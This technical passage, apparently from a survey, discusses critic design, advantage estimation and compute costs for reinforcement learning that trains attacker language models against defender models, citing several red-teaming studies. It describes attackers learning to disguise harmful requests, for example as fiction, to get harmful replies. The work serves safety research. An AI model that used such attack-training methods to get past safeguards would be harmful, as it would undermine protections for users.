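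Suppose the attacker privately plans to disguise a request as fiction, then writes its message. Under this rule, the critic cannot use the plan to estimate the value at the start of the attacker's turn, because the plan is part of the attacker's output. It can use the plan at the start of the defender's turn, since the defender's reply cannot change the plan. The critic cannot use the defender's private reasoning about that reply until the start of the next message.

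Venkatraman and colleagues tested critics with such hidden information on reasoning tasks. In Sudoku, where the model fills in one square per turn, the critic received the solved grid. This produced the largest improvement over an ordinary critic among their four experiments. They warn that too much additional context can make a critic worse, even when the information ought to help. They also gave the critic other responses to the same prompt, along with their scores, which could be useful here. For an attack, these could be other replies by the current defender to the same message, giving the critic fresh examples of its behavior, but the extra replies would have to be generated and judged.

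*Informed Asymmetric Actor-Critic* (Ebi, Ernst and colleagues, 2025) found that giving the critic carefully chosen signals could match or outperform giving it the full state in simulated tasks. One of the paper's tests for choosing a signal is whether it improves the critic's predictions. A developer could apply this test to private reasoning by training one critic with it and another without it, then comparing their errors on new episodes. *Centralized Critics for N-Agent Ad Hoc Teamwork* (2026) reports faster learning in a simple coordination game when the critic received every agent's history rather than only those of the controlled agents, but the agents in that game cooperate, unlike an attacker and a defender.

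The simplest way to combine the inputs is to join them as text, with a label on each part. The fixed facts should come first, followed by the messages in order. Most language models process each token using only that token and earlier ones, so a single pass over the whole transcript gives the value before every message without using later messages.

The critic could also use a separate encoder for each agent. *Safety-Contract Graph Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning for Autonomous Network Security Response* (2026) encodes the observations of each of five network-defence agents as 64 numbers, then feeds all 320 into a small value network. For an attacker and a defender, this would keep each model's context short. But the value network would receive only summaries, so it couldn't compare the wording of the goal with a particular sentence in the conversation.

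The critic can take facts such as the turn number as text or as numbers. Liu, Chen and colleagues allow both and used text in their experiments. They included the turn number because a model that earns a reward every round has less left to earn as the episode goes on. The turn number also matters when converting one opponent's value into the other's. If the defender earns 1 − R for each of several replies, its value is the number of replies still to come minus the attacker's value, rather than 1 minus the attacker's value.

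Two models can share a critic's weights without sharing information. In the design that *Tiny Refinements Elicit Resilience* calls centralized, the attacker and the sentinel use the same value network, but it computes each model's value from that model's own text. The partially shared design gives each model its own value network plus a copy of its opponent's encoder. The copy takes its weights from the opponent and receives no gradient. The paper recommends the partially shared design for opponents because a single network has to predict very different values for the two sides and could become unstable.

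### Fitting long conversations

A critic that receives everything needs a longer context than either actor. Suppose the goal, system prompts and scoring guide take up 1,500 tokens. In each round, the attacker writes 300 tokens of reasoning and a 150-token message, and the defender writes 500 tokens of reasoning and a 300-token reply. After five rounds, the critic's input is 7,750 tokens, or 3,750 without the two models' private reasoning.

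CoLLM-CC keeps only the most recent part of a long history, up to a fixed length. If an attacker's goal comes at the start of the input, this method deletes the goal first, and the critic loses the information that justified centralizing it. A safer rule would reserve space for the fixed facts and remove the oldest private reasoning before removing any messages. The program should apply the same rule when it trains the critic and when it uses the critic's values to compute advantages.

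Another solution is to compress the history. *Reinforcement Learning-Augmented LLM Agents for Collaborative Decision Making and Performance Optimization* (Qiu, Xu and Yue, 2025) describes a critic that is smaller than the actors and pools its representation of the transcript and tool logs. *Belief-Conditioned Multi-Agent Actor Critic for Decentralized LLM Collaboration* (Chen, Liu and Amato, 2026) replaces the transcript in the critic's input with a short learned summary from each model. The summaries are also trained to predict the partner's next action and hidden facts about the task, which provides a training signal even when rewards are rare. The critic loses no useful information if the summaries keep everything relevant to future rewards, but the training doesn't guarantee that they will.

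With opponents, this design would need a separate summary-writing network for each model. The network learns partly from the actors' losses and feeds its summaries to both the actors and the critic. If an attacker and a defender shared one, their losses would push its weights in conflicting directions.

### Values per token and per message

A message-level critic makes one prediction before each message, and every token in the message gets the same resulting advantage. A token-level critic predicts again before each token, so it can show roughly where a reply went wrong.

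*Turn-PPO* (Li, Zhou and colleagues, 2025) argues that token-level values are harder to learn in conversations because each step within a reply adds one token to the context, while a whole block of outside text arrives at once between replies. In the paper's tests, message-level values did better on Sokoban, a box-pushing puzzle, where they raised a 7-billion-parameter model's average reward from 2.90 to 3.74. The gains on WebShop, a simulated shopping site, were only 0.01 to 0.03 on rewards of 0.54 to 0.77. In both tasks, one model acts in an environment that does not learn.

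The two kinds of value can also work together. Chen, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *VETTA*, put two heads on one critic, one for whole responses and one for tokens. The response's advantage sets the average, and the token advantages adjust it up or down within the response:

$$A_j=A^{\text{message}}+\alpha\left(A_j^{\text{token}}-\overline{A^{\text{token}}}\right)$$

The bar marks the average over the response, and α controls the size of the adjustment. Suppose a defender's reply has four tokens and earns a reward of 0.1. The critic's predictions before the four tokens are 0.6, 0.6, 0.2 and 0.1. The message's advantage is 0.1 − 0.6 = −0.5. The token advantages, measured against the final reward, are −0.5, −0.5, −0.1 and 0, with an average of −0.275. With α = 1, the combined advantages are −0.725, −0.725, −0.325 and −0.225. The update still discourages the whole reply, but it discourages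 the opening more strongly, because that is where the defender committed to a harmful answer.

On WebShop and on ALFWorld, a set of household tasks described in text, combining token-level and message-level values gave a higher average success rate than using either alone. In attacker-defender training, token-level values seem most useful for the defender, because its first few words often determine whether it refuses or complies. But they also give the critic many more chances to be wrong, so message-level values are a sensible place to start.

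### Advantages over alternating turns

In a longer attack, comparing a model's values only at its own turns would let the opponent's luck into its advantage, just as CoLLM-CC's once-per-round comparison would in the one-turn game. Reading both models' values before every message avoids the problem. With no discount on later rewards, GAE becomes:

$$\hat A_i(b)=r_i(b)+V_i(b+1)-V_i(b)+\lambda\,\hat A_i(b+1)$$

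Here r_i(b) is any reward that arrives after message b. The sum includes surprises from the opponent's messages, weighted by λ, but model i updates only on the messages it wrote.

Take a two-round attack in which only the final reply earns a score. The attacker's value starts at 0.3 and rises to 0.4 after its first message, x₁. The defender refuses with y₁, and the value falls to 0.2. A better second message, x₂, raises it to 0.5, and then the defender gives a fully harmful reply, y₂, so R = 1. The defender's values are 1 minus these. The table shows the advantage that each message gives to the model that wrote it:

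| Message | Values before every message, λ = 0 | Values at own turns only, λ = 0 | λ = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| x₁, attacker | +0.1 | −0.1 | +0.7 |
| y₁, defender | +0.2 | −0.1 | −0.6 |
| x₂, attacker | +0.3 | +0.8 | +0.8 |
| y₂, defender | −0.5 | −0.5 | −0.5 |

The defender's refusal y₁ improved its position, and the estimate in the first column is positive. The estimate in the second column is negative because the attacker's next message happened to be strong. With λ = 1, the estimate counts the whole later failure against the refusal. If the critic's values are exact, all three estimates are correct on average, so over enough episodes the refusal would still be rewarded on average. The first estimate needs fewer episodes, but it depends most on the critic being right about the middle of the conversation.

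Chen, Yang and colleagues read the response's value at the last token of the context, just before the response begins, and they read the value for each later token at the token before it. Reading the defender's value one token too late would include the first word of the reply in the critic's input. If that word were "Sure", the baseline would already reflect the choice it was supposed to help evaluate, and the update would be biased.

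In a token-level version, each model's chain of surprises can jump from the last token of one response to the first token of its next. Chen, Yang and colleagues do this to skip text from the environment. With an attacker and a defender, the skipped text is the opponent's message, so a plain jump would bring back the problem in the table's second column. Keeping one extra value between the two messages prevents this.

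Li and colleagues found that λ and the discount γ both had to stay at 1 with token-level values, since even a slight reduction compounds over thousands of tokens. With one value per turn, λ = 0.9 and γ = 0.99 worked well. A program that reads values before every message takes two steps per round, so it would need a λ of about 0.95 to give the next round the same weight as their 0.9 does.

### Updating the critic

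The critic learns by moving each prediction towards its target, which is the old value plus the advantage estimate. The code in *Deep Reinforcement Learning* blocks gradients through the target, so that the critic can change only its prediction. PPO programs usually fix both targets and advantages before the first update, as Chen, Yang and colleagues do. CoLLM-CC instead recalculates its surprises in each pass over the stored data, after the critic has trained on those episodes.

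Many programs also whiten the advantages in a batch, rescaling them to an average of 0 and a standard deviation of 1. *T2SPO* (2026) computes the critic's targets before this step. Suppose that the defender's value is 0.9 and its reward is 0.1. The advantage is −0.8, and the target is −0.8 + 0.9 = 0.1. If whitening first turned the advantage into −2.5, the target would be −1.6, a return that the defender could never receive. Each model's advantages should also be whitened separately, or the model with the larger spread would set the size of the other's updates.

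Differences in scale affect the critic too. A defender with a large helpfulness reward may have returns between 0 and 3 while the attacker's stay between 0 and 1, so errors in predicting the defender's returns would dominate the training of a shared network. *EU-ETS under attack?* (2026), a study of the European carbon market, uses one critic with a separate head for each agent. It rescales each agent's targets by their own average and spread before computing the loss, then converts the predictions back to compute advantages. The same method would suit an attacker and a defender with different bonuses.

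There is no settled rule for the critic's learning rate. Li and colleagues report that the critic needed a rate 5 to 10 times the actor's, and that training could otherwise stall or diverge. They used 0.00001 for the critic and 0.000001 for the actor. But CoLLM-CC used a lower rate for its critic than for its actors in the writing and coding tasks, 0.000003 compared with 0.000005. An attacker and a defender both change the returns the critic predicts, which is a reason to try a higher rate for the critic than for the actors first.

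### Updating each model

The defender receives the attacker's message as ordinary text. Choosing a token is a discrete step, and the defender then retokenizes the text, so no gradient can pass from the defender's loss back into the attacker's weights. *Tiny Refinements Elicit Resilience* points this out in response to the concern that training the sentinel would also change the attacker. The attacker doesn't need this gradient because it learns from its own advantages.

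For each model, a mask restricts the loss to the tokens the model wrote. When the defender trains on a reply to a request for poison, the request is in its context and affects the probability of each token in the reply, but the loss does not include the probability of the request itself. If it did, the defender would also learn to write the attacks it receives. The loss should cover the model's private reasoning, since the model wrote that too.

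PPO then compares each model's new probabilities with its own old ones. A program that treats a whole message as one action can multiply all the token ratios together, but small changes compound. If every token in a 200-token message becomes 0.1% more likely, the message becomes about 22% more likely, which is outside the usual 20% clipping range. Li and colleagues saw far more clipping with whole-message ratios and argue that this protects training from unstable steps. They also suggest taking the geometric mean of the token ratios, which in this example gives 1.001. *T2SPO* adds up the logarithms of the token ratios and limits the total to between −20 and 20 to keep the final ratio from becoming too large for the computer to handle. Chen, Yang and colleagues clip each token separately even though part of their advantage comes from the whole message, so the choice of critic doesn't determine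 the choice of clipping.

Each model also needs its own KL reference, normally a frozen copy of itself from before training. A single reference would pull the attacker and defender towards the same behaviour. The attacker may need a weaker KL penalty so that it can explore unusual tactics, while a stronger one helps the defender stay useful on ordinary requests. *Tiny Refinements Elicit Resilience* subtracts the penalty from each model's reward, so its value heads also have to predict future penalties. The pseudocode instead puts the penalty directly into the actor's loss, so the critic only has to predict the judge's score and any bonuses.

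### Updating both models at once or in turn

Simultaneous updates train both models on the same batch of episodes. This makes full use of every sample, but each model adjusts to an opponent that is also changing. Alternating updates, which Wen and colleagues use, train one model at a time for one or more batches.

A very simple game shows why the order can matter. The attacker picks a number a and the defender picks a number b. The attacker's payoff is ab and the defender's is −ab, so the equilibrium is at a = b = 0. Each player follows its own gradient with step size η. If both move at once, the update is:

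$$a'=a+\eta b,\qquad b'=b-\eta a$$

Squaring and adding gives a′² + b′² = (1 + η²)(a² + b²), so the players move further from the equilibrium at every step. With η = 0.1, their distance from it grows by about 64% over 100 steps. If the updates alternate, so that the defender responds to the attacker's new number a′, the players circle the equilibrium at a roughly constant distance without reaching it. Language models are far more complicated, and sampling noise, clipping and KL penalties all affect how training behaves, so the game is only a reason to be careful with simultaneous updates.

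Alternating updates helps the critic. While the defender is frozen, only the attacker's changes can make the critic's values out of date. The program can also train the critic alone for a few batches after each swap, before the critic is used to update the next actor. Both heads can keep learning because every episode contains a return for each model. The main drawback is that each batch trains only one actor. Long phases also give the active model time to specialize against a fixed opponent, which is a reason to keep them short.

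Whichever schedule the program uses, the two models don't need the same number of updates. If the defender refuses nearly every attack, the attacker receives little useful signal. A developer could then give the attacker more updates or a higher learning rate until it starts to succeed again.

### Memory and compute

A common way of training large models takes about 16 bytes of memory per parameter. The weights and the gradients take 2 bytes each, a more precise copy of the weights takes 4, and the running averages kept by Adam, the usual optimizer, take 8. A frozen model needs only its weights, at 2 bytes per parameter. For models with 7 billion parameters, this comes to 112 GB in training and 14 GB frozen:

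| Models in memory | Total |
|---|---|
| Two actors in training, two frozen references and a frozen judge | 266 GB |
| The same with one full-size critic | 378 GB |
| The same with two full-size critics | 490 GB |

One critic therefore adds 42% to the memory needed, and two add 84%. These figures exclude the memory for processing text, which grows with the length of the critic's input. Using a judge that runs on another company's servers would save 14 GB.

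Low-rank adaptation (LoRA) needs much less memory in total because it freezes the original weights and trains only small additional matrices called adapters. Bullwinkel and colleagues turn the adapters off whenever they need the reference model, so the reference takes no extra memory. If the attacker, defender and critic all start from the same 7-billion-parameter model, they can share one frozen copy, each with its own adapter. If each adapter is 1% of the model's size, the whole system, including the judge, needs about 31 GB, of which the critic adds about 1 GB.

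Reading one token takes roughly 2 operations per parameter, and training on it takes roughly 6. Suppose each 7-billion-parameter model processes 1,000 tokens per episode. Generating and judging the text, computing the old and reference probabilities, and updating both actors once then take about 182 trillion operations. A critic adds 14 trillion to compute the values and 42 trillion for its update, an increase of 31%. The increase in time should be smaller, because models generate text one token at a time, which uses the hardware inefficiently. Li and colleagues describe generating episodes as the main bottleneck.

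Liu, Chen and colleagues measured the memory and time used in their coding task, with actors of 3 and 4 billion parameters. A version without a critic used 93.8 GB and took 4.5 hours on an H200, a high-end Nvidia processor. One centralized critic raised this to 107.4 GB and 11.1 hours, and two decentralized critics to 126.3 GB and 13.4 hours. The increase in memory is much smaller than one would expect from the estimate above, partly because the version without a critic kept more samples in memory at once. The times aren't directly comparable either, since the versions with critics made about 3.5 times as many updates.

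A critic can also be much smaller than the actors. Chen, Yang and colleagues kept only the first 2 of the original model's 28 layers. Compared with a full-depth critic, this cut the time spent on the critic by 87% on ALFWorld (household chores) and 91% on WebShop (online shopping), and success rates went up. If a 7-billion-parameter model has half a billion parameters in its input embeddings and the rest spread evenly over 28 layers, a critic cut down this way would have about 1 billion parameters and need 15 GB of memory instead of 112 GB. But a disguised request may be harder to evaluate than these tasks, because the critic has to work out what the attacker is really asking for and whether the defender will notice.

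## Experiments with shared and centralized critics

*Tiny Refinements Elicit Resilience* (2024) reports the closest published test of shared critics between opposed language models. It trained an attacker against a sentinel, a small model that adds a few words to the attacker's prompt to keep a third model's response safe, and compared three critic designs. Newer experiments use larger models and give the critic both models' information, but they train models that cooperate.

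### The sentinel study

The attacker and the sentinel both started as GPT-2, and the frozen target that responded to their prompts was also a version of GPT-2. In the text-continuation task, the attacker extended the first four words of a film review so that the target would continue with something hateful. In the instruction-following task, the attacker read three ordinary instructions and wrote a fourth, which was the only one the target received. A hate-speech classifier scored the target's responses from 0 to 1, first to the attacker's prompt alone and then to the prompt with the sentinel's words added. The attacker's reward came from the first score and the sentinel's from the second. The attacker and sentinel both trained with PPO and earned bonuses for novelty. Each critic design ran with five random seeds.

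An earlier run left the sentinel untrained. Both scores rose together as the attacker learned, so extra words alone did not protect the target.

The three designs were:

$$\begin{aligned}
\text{Independent:}\quad & V_A=f_A(g_A(e_A)), && V_S=f_S(g_S(e_S))\\
\text{Centralized:}\quad & V_A=f(g(e_A)), && V_S=f(g(e_S))\\
\text{Partially shared:}\quad & V_A=f_A\big([\,g_A(e_A),\ \mathrm{sg}(g'_S(e_A))\,]\big), && V_S=f_S\big([\,g_S(e_S),\ \mathrm{sg}(g'_A(e_S))\,]\big)
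\end{aligned}$$

The subscripts A and S stand for the attacker and the sentinel. Each e is the representation a model computes from its own text, g is an encoder, and f turns the encoder's output into a value. In the partially shared design, g′ is a copy of the opponent's encoder, and sg (stop-gradient) means training does not change the copy directly.

In text continuation, partial sharing performed about as well as independent critics, with rewards that were slightly higher and varied less late in training. In instruction following, the attackers provoked about as much toxicity under each design, but the sentinel trained with partial sharing removed clearly more of it.

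This gain can't have come from giving either critic more text, because even the copied encoder processes only the model's own text. There was also little hidden text to add, since the sentinel's input already contained the starting text and the attacker's prompt, and the attacker's reward did not depend on the sentinel. The paper's explanation is that the shared parts learn from the different experiences of the two models. The gain may also have come from the critic's larger size, since it had two encoders instead of one. An independent critic with two encoders of its own would have tested this, but it was not one of the three designs.

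According to the paper's appendix, the work concentrated on weights because the starting text can serve as MAPPO's global state for both models, leaving only the question of which weights to share. This argument is reasonable for the sentinel game, but not for a game in which the defender's critic could learn a hidden goal or the attacker's critic could learn a hidden system prompt.

The paper's concern that a fully shared critic would be unstable between competitors is easiest to see where the attacker's turn ends and the sentinel's begins, because the critic evaluates almost the same words for both. If the attacker's expected return is 0.9 and the sentinel's is −0.1, a single output fitted to both would settle at 0.4, which is wrong by 0.5 for each. Both models start as copies of GPT-2, but their representations diverge during training, which gives the critic some way to tell them apart.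 Giving each model its own output head, or labelling the input with the model's role, would remove the conflict. The concern therefore justifies keeping some weights separate, but not withholding either side's information from the critic.

The later tests are better evidence for training against an opponent than for any particular critic. One test used 500 questions designed to draw out harmful answers, with Llama-2-7B-Chat as the target and a 1.1-billion-parameter sentinel. A sentinel trained on a fixed collection of toxic prompts reduced the target's toxicity score from 0.16 to 0.11, but also reduced correctness from 0.75 to 0.62. After further training against the attacker, toxicity fell to 0.09 and correctness rose to 0.70.

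### CoLLM-CC with cooperating models

The strongest evidence that a centralized critic can help language models comes from a paper by Liu, Chen and colleagues at the 2026 International Conference on Machine Learning. They compared CoLLM-CC, described in the previous section, with two alternatives. CoLLM-DC gives each model its own critic, which receives only that model's history. MAGRPO (multi-agent group relative policy optimization) has no critic and uses the average return of several sampled responses as its baseline.

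All the models came from Alibaba's Qwen family. In the writing tasks, two 1.7-billion-parameter models each wrote part of a summary or an introduction. The other tasks paired a 3-billion-parameter model with a 4-billion-parameter one. In the first Minecraft task, they spelled out words in blocks, and in the second they built a house while spiders attacked. The scores below are percentages averaged over five runs:

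| Task | Rounds | Measure | MAGRPO | CoLLM-DC | CoLLM-CC |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Summarizing Reddit posts | 1 | Writing score | 93.5 | 95.4 | 95.2 |
| Expanding scientific abstracts | 1 | Writing score | 93.1 | 94.1 | 95.0 |
| Writing code | 2 | Pass rate | 74.3 | 59.1 | 75.2 |
| Spelling words in Minecraft | 4 | Overlap with the plan | 50.6 | 44.6 | 68.5 |
| Building a house in Minecraft | 4 | Overlap with the plan | 50.9 | 46.8 | 52.7 |

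The critics' similar performance on the writing tasks is unsurprising. Both models received the same post or abstract, so a critic that saw only one model's prompt missed almost nothing. The tasks also had only one round, so there was no later value to bootstrap from and the critic served only as a baseline.

On the coding task, the centralized critic's advantage over MAGRPO was that it stabilized in fewer steps, about 2,000 for CoLLM-CC compared with about 5,000 for MAGRPO. Their final scores differed by 0.9 points, which is less than one problem in a test set of 16. Using fewer samples may not have saved any time, because the full CoLLM-CC run took about two and a half times as long as the MAGRPO run. If training time grew in proportion to the number of steps, both methods would have stabilized after about the same number of hours. The full runs used similar numbers of samples, with 9,640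 for MAGRPO, 8,592 for CoLLM-DC and 8,438 for CoLLM-CC.

CoLLM-DC did worse on this task than training without a critic. Its results fluctuated late in training, and it finished 15 points behind MAGRPO. Liu, Chen and colleagues attribute this to the sparse reward, since one wrong token can break a program and make the reward drop suddenly. They also argue that a critic limited to one model's history has trouble adjusting as the other model changes, and that this problem accumulates over several rounds.

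The largest gain was in spelling words in Minecraft, where CoLLM-CC scored 18 points higher than MAGRPO. When building the house, the difference in overlap was under 2 points, but the players kept 86.4% of their health with CoLLM-CC, compared with 80.2% with MAGRPO and 43.8% with CoLLM-DC. Each Minecraft task had only eight training examples and two test examples, so these results could depend heavily on the particular buildings.

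MAGRPO was also at a disadvantage in Minecraft because of the way it samples. After every round, it generates K joint responses from each history, so the episode branches into a tree. With n models and H rounds, the number of responses is:

$$N=\frac{nK(K^H-1)}{K-1}$$

Two models need 8 responses for an ordinary four-round episode, but 60 if every round branches K = 2 ways and 680 if K = 4. Liu, Chen and colleagues therefore reduced K from 4 to 2 for the Minecraft tasks, which made MAGRPO's baseline noisier. A method without a critic could instead sample several complete episodes from the same starting point and compare their returns. The Minecraft results show that a centralized critic can beat a method that branches at every round, but not that it would beat this simpler one.

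In their conference slides, Liu, Chen and colleagues describe the writing tasks as short with dense rewards, the coding task as short with sparse rewards, and the Minecraft tasks as long. They conclude that the centralized critic helps when tasks are long or rewards are sparse. The results fit this conclusion, but the tasks also differ in subject, in how much each model can see and, for Minecraft, in the size of MAGRPO's groups. Lengthening one task while keeping everything else fixed would better show how much the number of rounds matters.

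### BCMAAC and the critic's input

Chen, Liu and Amato tested whether a centralized critic does better with the short learned summaries described in the previous section than with the full histories that CoLLM-CC uses. In their method, belief-conditioned multi-agent actor-critic (BCMAAC), each summary covers structured facts, such as the parts of a map the model has seen and the messages it has received.

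The summarizing network learns to predict hidden facts and the partner's next type of action. It learns from correct answers in the environment's internal records, which the program uses only in training. In one Minecraft task, for example, the network predicts which pillars could safely support a bridge, something the model has to explore to find out.

Pairs of 4-billion-parameter Qwen models attempted six tasks lasting two to four rounds. The tasks split information or abilities between the partners. In the phone task, one model could read contacts and messages but only the other could change them. The file task used the same division for a set of files, and in the two search tasks each model had access to different sources. The table gives success rates for the Minecraft, phone and file tasks and answer-matching scores for the search tasks, averaged over five runs:

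| Task | One trained model | Critic reads histories | Predicts partner only | Predicts facts only | BCMAAC |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gathering resources in Minecraft | 70.1 | 78.4 | 83.7 | 88.9 | 92.8 |
| Building a bridge in Minecraft | 30.1 | 80.6 | 89.3 | 84.8 | 94.4 |
| Searching in two languages | 51.9 | 45.1 | 50.9 | 51.6 | 53.2 |
| Combining tables and text | 19.7 | 47.6 | 49.4 | 53.3 | 58.5 |
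| Using a phone | 55.8 | 59.2 | 64.5 | 70.4 | 77.5 |
| Managing files | 66.9 | 58.9 | 64.6 | 71.2 | 73.0 |

On every task, BCMAAC beat the critic that read full histories, by an average of about 13 points. Predicting hidden facts helped more than predicting the partner's action on five of the six tasks. The exception was bridge building, where the models had to divide up the construction. Using both kinds of prediction worked better than using either alone.

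BCMAAC gives the summaries to the actors as well as the critic, so these gains do not measure the effect of the critic alone. An actor that receives a good summary of what it knows could choose better actions even with the same critic. The two partial versions in the table change what the summarizing network learns to predict, but the actors and the critic both still receive its summaries. Giving the summaries only to the critic would separate these effects.

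The test sets were also small, with only three maps for bridge building, where BCMAAC's standard deviation was almost 10 points. On two tasks, a single trained model beat the pair whose critic read full histories. Chen, Liu and Amato attribute the file task result to the overhead of passing information from one model to the other. They expect summaries to help less when a short history is enough or when the models can see nearly everything.

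### What could carry over to opponents

The attacker's critic can reduce noise over a long episode whether the attacker and defender share a reward or have opposite ones, because it only needs to predict the attacker's return. In a five-round attack, it can estimate the attacker's chances after the second round, so that luck in the last three rounds has less effect on the update. A long attack with a single score at the end resembles the tasks on which CoLLM-CC gained most. The gains should be smaller in a one-turn attack, where a critic limited to the attacker's information can often do just as well.

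The problem that a changing partner caused for CoLLM-DC should also arise between opponents. It could be worse there, because an improving partner usually raises the shared return, while an improving defender lowers the attacker's return from messages that used to work. A centralized critic solves only part of this problem, because it still has to relearn its value estimates when the defender changes.

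Experiments with single models suggest that a critic can benefit from information hidden from the model. *Best Practice Critic Optimization* (2026) gave the critic, but not the model, the reference answers to the mathematics problems used in training. The training reward rose faster, and the critic's predictions accounted for more of the variation in returns. The score on a separate mathematics competition also rose faster at first, but it peaked earlier and then declined, which the paper treats as a sign of overfitting to a small dataset. An attacker and a defender trained on a short list of goals could overfit in the same way if their critic receives the goals.

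Other parts of the cooperative results depend on the shared reward. CoLLM-CC sends the same learning signal to both models, which in an attacker-defender setup would train the defender to help the attacker. Some of the gains also came from better teamwork. In the coding task, the main model learned to write fallback code in case its partner's helper function failed, and BCMAAC's models learned when to pass on facts their partners needed. An attacker is not rewarded for helping the defender. Predicting the other model's next action could still be useful, since an attacker benefits from anticipating a refusal.

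The measure of success also has to change. When two models share a reward, a higher return means that the team has improved. An attack success rate of 30% could come from a strong attacker facing a strong defender or from a weak attacker facing a weak one. The sentinel study combined its two scores into one measure of error, which with equal weights is:

$$\tfrac12\,(1-R_{\text{attacker}})+\tfrac12\,R_{\text{sentinel}}$$

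The measure can fall to zero when the two scores come from different responses, one without the sentinel's words and one with them. If an attacker and a defender are scored on the same response, both scores equal R, so the measure is always one half regardless of how good the models are.

A fair comparison of critics would therefore test each trained attacker against defenders from the other training runs, and each defender against attackers from the other runs. Lowe and colleagues did this with MADDPG in their small competitive games. The comparison would also need to test how the defenders answer ordinary requests, since a defender that refused everything would look safe.

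### The missing direct test

Searches of a large preprint archive for work from 2025 and 2026 found no study that trains two opposed language models with a learned critic that receives both sides' information. The searches did not cover the wider web, so one may exist elsewhere. Several recent systems have some of the necessary parts.

*L2M-AID* (2025) uses language models in a system that defends industrial equipment from cyberattacks, and trains its agents using MAPPO with a centralized critic. But all the agents sharing that critic are cooperating defenders. *Playing social deduction games with reinforcement fine-tuned large language models* (2026) has players with conflicting aims and hidden roles. Its training environment records the hidden state and produces rewards for particular players, roles or sides. Training therefore uses central information, but to reward what players did rather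 than to estimate their future rewards, as a critic would.

Two other systems train one model to play both sides of zero-sum games. *SPIRAL* (2025) estimates advantages separately for each role, because a game may favor one side, such as the player who moves first. *GameSmith* (Li, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) extends this approach to hundreds of game variants. Its baseline combines the average return from other plays of the same game with a prediction based on the game's rules and size, then adds a value for the current position. The game's code computes that value, so there is no critic to train. This works when a program can evaluate a position, as in a board game, but no simple program can measure how close a conversation is to producing a harmful answer.

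*Reflections and Fragments* (2026) avoids this problem by using a judge. It trains an attacker and a defender as separate adapters on one frozen model. After each defender reply, the judge scores how much harmful progress the conversation has made so far, from 0 to 100. An increase in the score rewards the attacker and penalizes the defender. Both models therefore get feedback before the conversation ends, which is one of the main benefits of a critic. However, the score measures harm already done. If the attacker spends two rounds on harmless messages that make the defender more likely to comply later, the score may not change, even though a good critic would predict a higher return for the attacker.

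## Training attackers and defenders without a critic

Most recent systems that train an attacker and a defender together have no value function. They evaluate an output by comparing it with other outputs, so they often generate more text but have no critic to train or keep in memory. Four systems show the main ways of doing this: Self-RedTeam (Liu and colleagues), MAGIC (Wen and colleagues), AdvGRPO (Bullwinkel and colleagues), and AdvGame, which Paulus, Kulikov and colleagues (2026) introduced in *Safety Alignment of LMs via Non-cooperative Games*.

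### Three replacements for the value function

MAGIC and AdvGRPO use group relative policy optimization (GRPO), which the Chinese company DeepSeek introduced in 2024 to train a mathematics model. The program samples a group of G outputs for the same input, scores each one, and computes:

$$A_i=\frac{r_i-\bar r}{s_r}$$

Here r_i is the reward for output i, the bar marks the group's average reward, and s_r is the standard deviation of the group's rewards. The average replaces the critic's prediction. Every token in output i gets the advantage A_i.

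Suppose the defender writes eight replies to one message, and the judge labels six safe and two harmful. Each safe reply gets a reward of 1 and each harmful one gets 0, so the mean reward is 0.75 and the standard deviation is 0.433. Each safe reply then gets an advantage of 0.25 ÷ 0.433 = +0.58, and each harmful one gets −0.75 ÷ 0.433 = −1.73. The advantages add up to zero across the group.

Dividing by the standard deviation gives rare failures more weight. If only one of the eight replies were harmful, its advantage would be −2.65. The division also removes information about how far apart the scores were. If the judge gave six replies a harm score of 0.01 and the other two 0.03, all eight would be safe, but their advantages would again be +0.58 and −1.73. Small errors by the judge can therefore produce full-sized updates once the defender is safe. MAGIC largely avoids this because its judge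 sorts replies into a few categories.

Strictly speaking, the group average is not a valid baseline, because it includes the reward of the reply it is compared with. Without the division, this would only shrink the average update by 1/G of its size, or one eighth in this example.

Self-RedTeam uses REINFORCE++, which needs only one output per input. REINFORCE++ takes the output's reward, subtracts a penalty for drifting from the original model, then subtracts the batch average and divides by the batch standard deviation. Liu and colleagues found that they had to calculate the average and standard deviation separately for the attacker and the defender. If attackers earned 0.3 on average and defenders 0.7, a shared average of 0.5 would make most attacks look worse than they were and most replies look better.

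A batch average does not account for how difficult each message was. In the earlier example, x₁ gets a harmful reply 10% of the time and x₂ 50% of the time. The defender's average reward over both is 0.7, so a safe reply to either message gets an advantage of +0.3 before rescaling. The true advantage is +0.1 after x₁ and +0.5 after x₂. These errors add noise but do not change the direction of the average update.

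AdvGame's judge gives no scores. It reads two replies to the same message and picks the better one. The defender then learns through direct preference optimization (DPO), which minimizes:

$$-\log\sigma\left(\beta\left[\log\frac{\pi(y_w\mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_w\mid x)}-\log\frac{\pi(y_l\mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_l\mid x)}\right]\right)$$

Here y_w is the winning reply, y_l is the losing one, and π_ref is a frozen copy of the original model. The function σ turns any number into a probability. β sets how strongly training keeps the model close to its original behaviour, and was 0.1 in AdvGame. Minimizing this loss makes the winning reply more likely relative to the losing one.

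DPO needs no baseline because it assumes that the probability that one reply is preferred to another, σ(R(y) − R(y′)), depends only on the difference between their rewards. Anything that raises or lowers both rewards equally, such as the difficulty of the message, cancels out.

### What the comparisons estimate in a one-turn game

In a one-turn game, averaging the judge's harm scores over several replies to the same message estimates V(z, x) directly. In the example with eight replies, the average is 0.25, which estimates the attacker's expected score after sending that message. The replies all come from the current defender, so the estimate is never out of date.

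The estimate also reflects the hidden goal without any extra input, because all eight replies answer a message written for the same z and the judge scores them against that z. In the car-lock example, a group of replies to a thief would average about 0.4 and a group of replies to an owner about 0.8, even though the defender reads the same question in both cases. A centralized critic would have to receive the goal as input and learn this difference. For the defender in a one-turn game, groups therefore provide much of what a centralized critic is supposed to add.

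The drawback is sampling error. If a message succeeds half the time, the average of eight scores has a standard error of 0.18, and reducing this to 0.1 would take 25 replies. A critic with a typical error of 0.1 would be as accurate as the average of those 25 replies. However, a critic can repeat the same mistake in every batch, whereas sampling errors average out.

Sampling in groups helps the attacker less. When MAGIC trains its attacker, it samples several messages for the same goal but only one reply to each. The group average estimates V(z), which is a suitable baseline, but each message's score still depends on a single reply. In the earlier two-message example, the defender's sampling accounted for 0.17 of the score's variance of 0.21, and all of that 0.17 remains in the attacker's signal.

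Sampling m replies to each message and averaging their scores would reduce the 0.17 to 0.17/m. With eight messages and eight replies to each, it would fall to about 0.02, but the defender would have to write 64 replies instead of 8. If both models train on the same batch, those replies can also serve as eight groups for training the defender, but if the defender is frozen, they help train only the attacker.

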